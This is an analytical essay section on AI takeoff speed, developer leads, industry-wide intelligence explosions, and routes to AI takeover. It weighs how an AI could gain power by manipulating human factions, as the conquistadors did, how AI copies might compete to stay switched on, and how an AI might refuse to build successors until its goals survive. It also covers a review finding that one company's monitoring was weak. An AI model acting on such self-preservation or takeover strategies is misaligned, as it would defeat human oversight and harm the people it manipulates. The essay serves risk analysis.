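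*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 35 human laboratories ran a community of 936 AI research agents for twelve weeks, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded their own journal. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. People chose the research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

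Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that raters who didn't know which papers came from agents scored the agents' papers higher than recent human papers on rigor but lower on novelty and significance. We would expect these scores if the agents were good critics but their ideas varied too little. But the scores could also result from a lack of originality in each agent. Most of the experiments also used small language models, so agents could check the results by running code.

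### Easy and hard cases for a closed system

Mathematics is the easiest kind of research for a closed group because a program can do much of the criticism. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* reports that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew their proof of the conjecture in 2019 after another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, found what looked like a fatal flaw. PSI's proof passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every step. Lean rejects a wrong step even if a million copies of the model believe it, so shared blind spots do much less harm.

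An elaborate team may not be necessary if the checker is good enough. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

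Medicine is much harder. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. If each test takes three months and depends on the result of the last, a laboratory can complete at most 20 rounds in five years. A million AI researchers could run more tests at once and choose them better, but they would still be limited to 20 rounds.

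Some knowledge also never gets written down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. An AI that had read every paper on these lasers might have had the same problem, though it could have learned by trial and error or by hiring someone who knew how to build one.

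If a closed group of AIs chose its own research direction in a field where results cannot be checked quickly, and turned out to be right, that would show convincingly that copies of a model can supply the judgement in research as well as the labour. For example, the group might develop a treatment for a previously untreatable disease, with people only carrying out the experiments it ordered.

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine. Programs can check much of the coding, but they can't show which questions are worth asking, and small experiments may not reveal the value of ideas that help most in large training runs, such as the transformer. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) considers fully autonomous research agents too limited in their ideas and too inclined to make small improvements to what they already have. Copies with these habits could greatly speed up routine AI research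 but add much less to the search for new methods.

### What each social claim would change

The claim that intelligence arises through society barely weakens the case for a fast takeoff, because language models have already learned most of what people learn from society. They would still depend on people only for knowledge that hasn't been written down.

If intelligence consists in social relations, a takeoff would take a different form, in which those relations are between copies of the AI inside a company. Critics could answer that only relations between independent people count, but they would then have to explain what copies can't do without such people. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof makes it harder to argue that copies need them for mathematics.

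The claim that intelligence works better in groups also mostly affects the form the AI system takes. A company could use teams of agents for work that divides easily and single agents for the rest. Mistakes the AIs have in common would probably slow progress somewhat, especially where there is no automatic check, and would make it riskier to let the AIs approve one another's work.

The claim that intelligence needs society in order to act gives the strongest reason to expect a slower takeoff, since experiments and factories take time and still depend on people. But an AI company already has staff, chips and electricity, and can test much of its software within hours. Dependence on society would therefore delay what the AI could do in the outside world more than it would slow improvements to its software.

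## Would the first system to pull ahead gain lasting control?

The first company to automate AI research could still be far from controlling the world. Fast improvement and takeover by one agent could each happen without the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI that rewrites itself. Several companies could go through it at similar speeds without any of them being in charge. Even in a slow takeoff, an AI only slightly better than its rivals might take over if it was good at finding allies.

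### From a lead to a singleton

In Bostrom's argument, one project gets ahead during a fast takeoff and its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage. The project then uses this advantage to stop its rivals and form a singleton.

Whether one project gets that far ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. Leading projects in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years apart. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts ten years, several projects will go through it together. The outcome is much less clear for a takeoff between these extremes.

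A project might also have an advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't try to conquer the world. Bostrom suggests that human leaders hold back because they dislike risk, want things besides power and have to get their colleagues to agree. An AI with one overriding goal might have none of these reasons. But the United States still had only about nine bombs in 1946, so it may not have had a decisive advantage.

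### Would copies keep the same goals?

If the singleton were made of many AI copies, the copies would need to share whatever goals kept its central agency in power, but they could disagree about other things.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that agents copied from one model may have fewer conflicts with each other than people do. This is plausible for a goal such as making paperclips, because it doesn't matter which copy makes them. It is less plausible for a goal such as staying switched on, because even identical copies would be rivals if there were 1,000 of them and enough chips for only 500. Copies that work on different jobs and keep different notes could also come to interpret the same goal differently.

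An AI's goals are less likely to survive retraining than copying, because retraining changes the model. If each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the original goals have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. A fast intelligence explosion would fit more generations into a year, so the goals would have more chances to change. An AI that cared about its goals might therefore refuse to build a successor until it knew how to pass them on, which would slow the explosion. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes that Agent-4 solves this problem.

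### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a company builds a system that makes its research ten times faster, while a rival is three months behind and still working at the old pace. By the time the rival matches that first system, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. That is roughly the difference between the best models of June 2024 and those of December 2026.

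If the rival then also speeds up tenfold, the lead stops growing. The rival is still only three calendar months behind, but each of those months now contains ten months of research at the old pace.

The result changes a lot if the rival can learn from the leader. Suppose a fixed share of the leader's progress leaks to the rival immediately, in addition to what the rival discovers for itself. The leader's advantage when the rival reaches the leader's starting point, in months of old-pace progress, is

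lead = (3 × speed-up) ÷ (1 + speed-up × share that leaks)

| Leader's speed-up | Lead if nothing leaks | Lead if 10% leaks | Lead if 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| 30 times | 90 months | 22.5 months | 5.6 months |

Without leaks, the lead grows in proportion to the speed-up. With a 10% leak, the lead at this point stays below 30 months however fast the leader goes, because a faster leader also leaks more. With a 50% leak, the limit is six months.

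The example also assumes that the rival gets no help from its own AI, which is unlikely because, as Christiano argued, a slightly worse version usually comes first. If the rival's slightly worse systems already made its research eight times faster, the rival would reach the leader's starting point in about 11 days. By then, the leader would have gained less than four months of progress at the old pace. So a short lead can become a huge one only if the speed-up arrives suddenly and very little leaks to rivals.

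### Why leads shrink and grow

Rivals can learn from a leader without stealing anything. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and even an announcement can help. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1 did better with more computing power to think with, and this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. If a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its outputs, which is usually much cheaper than repeating the discoveries.

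Theft could close a gap even faster. A rival that stole the leader's trained model would have an equally good AI researcher the same day. The rival would still need enough chips to run many copies, and it wouldn't automatically get the leader's experimental results or plans for the next model.

The leader can protect its lead by publishing less and keeping its best models for internal use. This already happens to some extent. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. But a company that doesn't sell access to its best model gives up revenue it may need to buy chips.

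A leader could also use a temporary advantage to get a more durable one. Forethought suggests that a company with much better algorithms could attract more investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for rules that favored it, or sabotage its competitors by breaking into their computers. Buying chips is probably the most important of these steps, because a rival that can copy an algorithm in a day would still have to build its own data centers.

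### A research community can run away when no company does

Leaks can also make the whole field faster. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition for improvements to build on themselves:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

- a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and everything else between a discovery and the next system.
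- σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

As with Chan and colleagues' *r*, the feedback builds on itself when R is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. If a is 3, σ is 2 and only half the benefit gets through (χ = 0.5), R is 0.75. If the company gets better at using what its AI discovers and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2.

Burtsev then extends this to several organizations that learn from one another. Consider a simplified example with three companies. In each round, an improvement at one company leads to another 60% as large at the same company, and to one 30% as large at each of the others. None of the companies could sustain the process alone. This is what happens after one of them makes a discovery worth 100 units:

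| Round | Gain at the company that made the discovery | Gain at each of the other two | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| 2 | 54 | 45 | 144 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 172.8 |

The total grows by 20% a round, but the company that made the discovery soon gains little more than the others. Without sharing, the discovering company's gains would be 60, then 36, then about 22. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen across an industry without any company gaining much of a lead.

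Burtsev also simulates three kinds of AI race. In one, secretive laboratories share very little, the gaps between them grow, and they take 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In another, more open developers put in 20% less effort but learn a lot from one another, and they take about 2.8 years. In the third, global blocs put in 20% more effort but exchange ideas more slowly, and they take about 4.5 years.

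Burtsev chose the numbers in these simulations to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. But the simulations show a difficulty for policy, because sharing makes it harder for one company to take over but may also leave everyone less time to make AI safe.

### How far apart developers are now

The clearest public figures compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a closed model first matched each leading open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

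These gaps grow and shrink as companies release new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and the other 29 days of its gap are the time since then. Several earlier open-weight models were two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, and cites an average lag of about four months from Epoch AI. It also finds that this task length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models have been catching up on this measure. They are further behind at breaking into computers, which matters more for a takeover. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the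 best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models.

Public rankings are less useful for comparing the leading companies with closed models with one another. Closed systems held the top four places in the ranking Mozilla used in September, but the race to automate research depends on the models companies use internally. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company could therefore have a longer lead than outsiders know, or wrongly think it is ahead.

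Test scores also leave out computing power. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hardly anyone could run a million copies of it. An open-weight model three months behind the leader is a much weaker competitor if its users have a hundredth of the leader's chips.

### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

An AI that was brilliant at research would still need factories, energy and raw materials. If it had a three-month lead, a construction company would have only three months to build it a power station before rivals caught up, however fast the research went.

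In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. If the available chips and electricity could already support eight times what human-level AI needs, and capacity grew by about 25% a year, reaching 100 times would take around ten years. A fast takeoff would then require either much better algorithms or a lot of spare capacity at the start.

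Forethought considers whether a country that led in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting, just by outgrowing everyone else. Countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative size. If AI can do most kinds of work, though, a larger economy can build more AI workers and robots, which make it grow faster still. Forethought uses this equation:

output = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

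Y is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2, another starts with 1, and k is 0.01. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years and about 51 times after 49 years.

This result changes if the other countries trade freely with one another, because they then grow like one large economy and the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US share could rise to about 70% if AI did for the country what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

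The leader would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, and Forethought considers this the strongest objection. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and materials, most of which are in other countries. If American AI systems showed German workers how to build better robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. The American government could ban such deals, but a ban would cost American companies a lot of money and might send their customers to China.

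The members of a winning alliance would have reason to worry too. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might hold the group together, but nobody could be sure of this.

Even a large lead might be temporary, because a leader that reaches the limits of technology has to slow down while others catch up. Forethought suggests the leader could prevent this by seizing resources in space first. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest could stay ahead permanently. This assumes that other countries couldn't reach those resources in time, or wouldn't stop the leader from taking them.

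One company would find it harder to outgrow the world. It would first need a near-monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought imagines the company then buying $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If that capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. With a lead of only three months, its capital would have to double about every ten days to reach the same amount.

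Forethought originally expected that, soon after human-level AI, physical capital would take around a year to double. At that rate nine doublings would take around nine years, and by then the company would almost certainly have lost its monopoly. Forethought later found faster doubling more plausible, because a software intelligence explosion might already have produced AI much better than human-level. It still calls this outcome plausible but unlikely. Governments would have strong reasons to step in, since a company with more factories than a superpower could also make more weapons.

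### What the conquistadors suggest about allies

A conqueror can sometimes win with fewer resources than everyone else combined. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small AI might take over with modest advantages because small groups of Europeans did so in the sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. By the final attack on its capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Only about 1% of his army was Spanish, yet the Spanish ended up in control and later broke their treaties with their allies.

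Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He took the emperor hostage, gave orders through him and later ruled through local puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons, but by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the conquests, and guesses that the conquerors also had more experience with strategy and diplomacy. An AI could follow a similar plan without building an army of robots. It might advise one human faction against another and gradually make the winners depend on it to stay in power.

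Critics objected that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed many people during the war in Mexico, and an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added a condition that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long history books. Afonso's success supports Kokotajlo's case because it didn't depend on plague or civil war, but Afonso wanted to hold ports, not to conquer whole empires. Both full conquests took place during epidemics, so it is hard to be confident that they would have succeeded without disease.

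The comparison still shows that control can depend more on alliances than on total resources. That makes strategic skill more important, and an AI's strategic skill may lag behind its research skill. The Aztecs' neighbors had no Spanish advisers to warn them, but if an AI today offered to help one country defeat another, the governments involved would have AI advisers of their own. Those advisers would help less if they were all copies of the same model.

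### If general AI comes as a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that the first AI able to do everything people do will be a single system. They describe a "patchwork AGI" in which many limited agents with different skills, tools and information hire or consult one another. This is similar to Drexler's collection of AI services.

Their main argument is that using the most powerful model for every job would be wasteful, so businesses will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. Progress would then depend less on building the most powerful model than on finding the right agent for each task. Part of their case is already out of date. They pointed out that most models couldn't complete programming tasks longer than about three hours, but Mozilla gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer one of the best models.

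Forethought imagines a leader that has something valuable and has to keep it from spreading. In a patchwork, by contrast, the abilities are spread out from the beginning, so a company that built the best model would still need other people's agents, data and equipment, and would have to control the network to take over.

One company might gain lasting control if most of the agents were copies of its model. The agents' behavior would still depend on that company even if thousands of businesses owned and used them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that someone could suddenly make a network much more capable by introducing a better coordinator, a system that decides which agent does what. The coordinator wouldn't have to be better than the other agents at their own jobs. It could even set the goals itself and hire people for physical work.

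A patchwork of agents may also be harder to notice. Regulators can test a single model before its release, but no one test would show that a network of agents had become generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking which problems groups of agents can solve that no member can solve alone, and watching for small clusters of agents that become permanent centers of activity.

### Why the risk from current models seemed low

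In August 2026 Anthropic reported a low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its attempts to train the models to behave well.

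The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the private version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

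This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives little reason to expect later ones to be safe. If a model is harmless mostly because it lacks certain skills, that protection lasts only until a successor acquires them. A company that suddenly pulled ahead would have less time to build better safeguards, and its rivals' models might be too far behind to help contain its new model.
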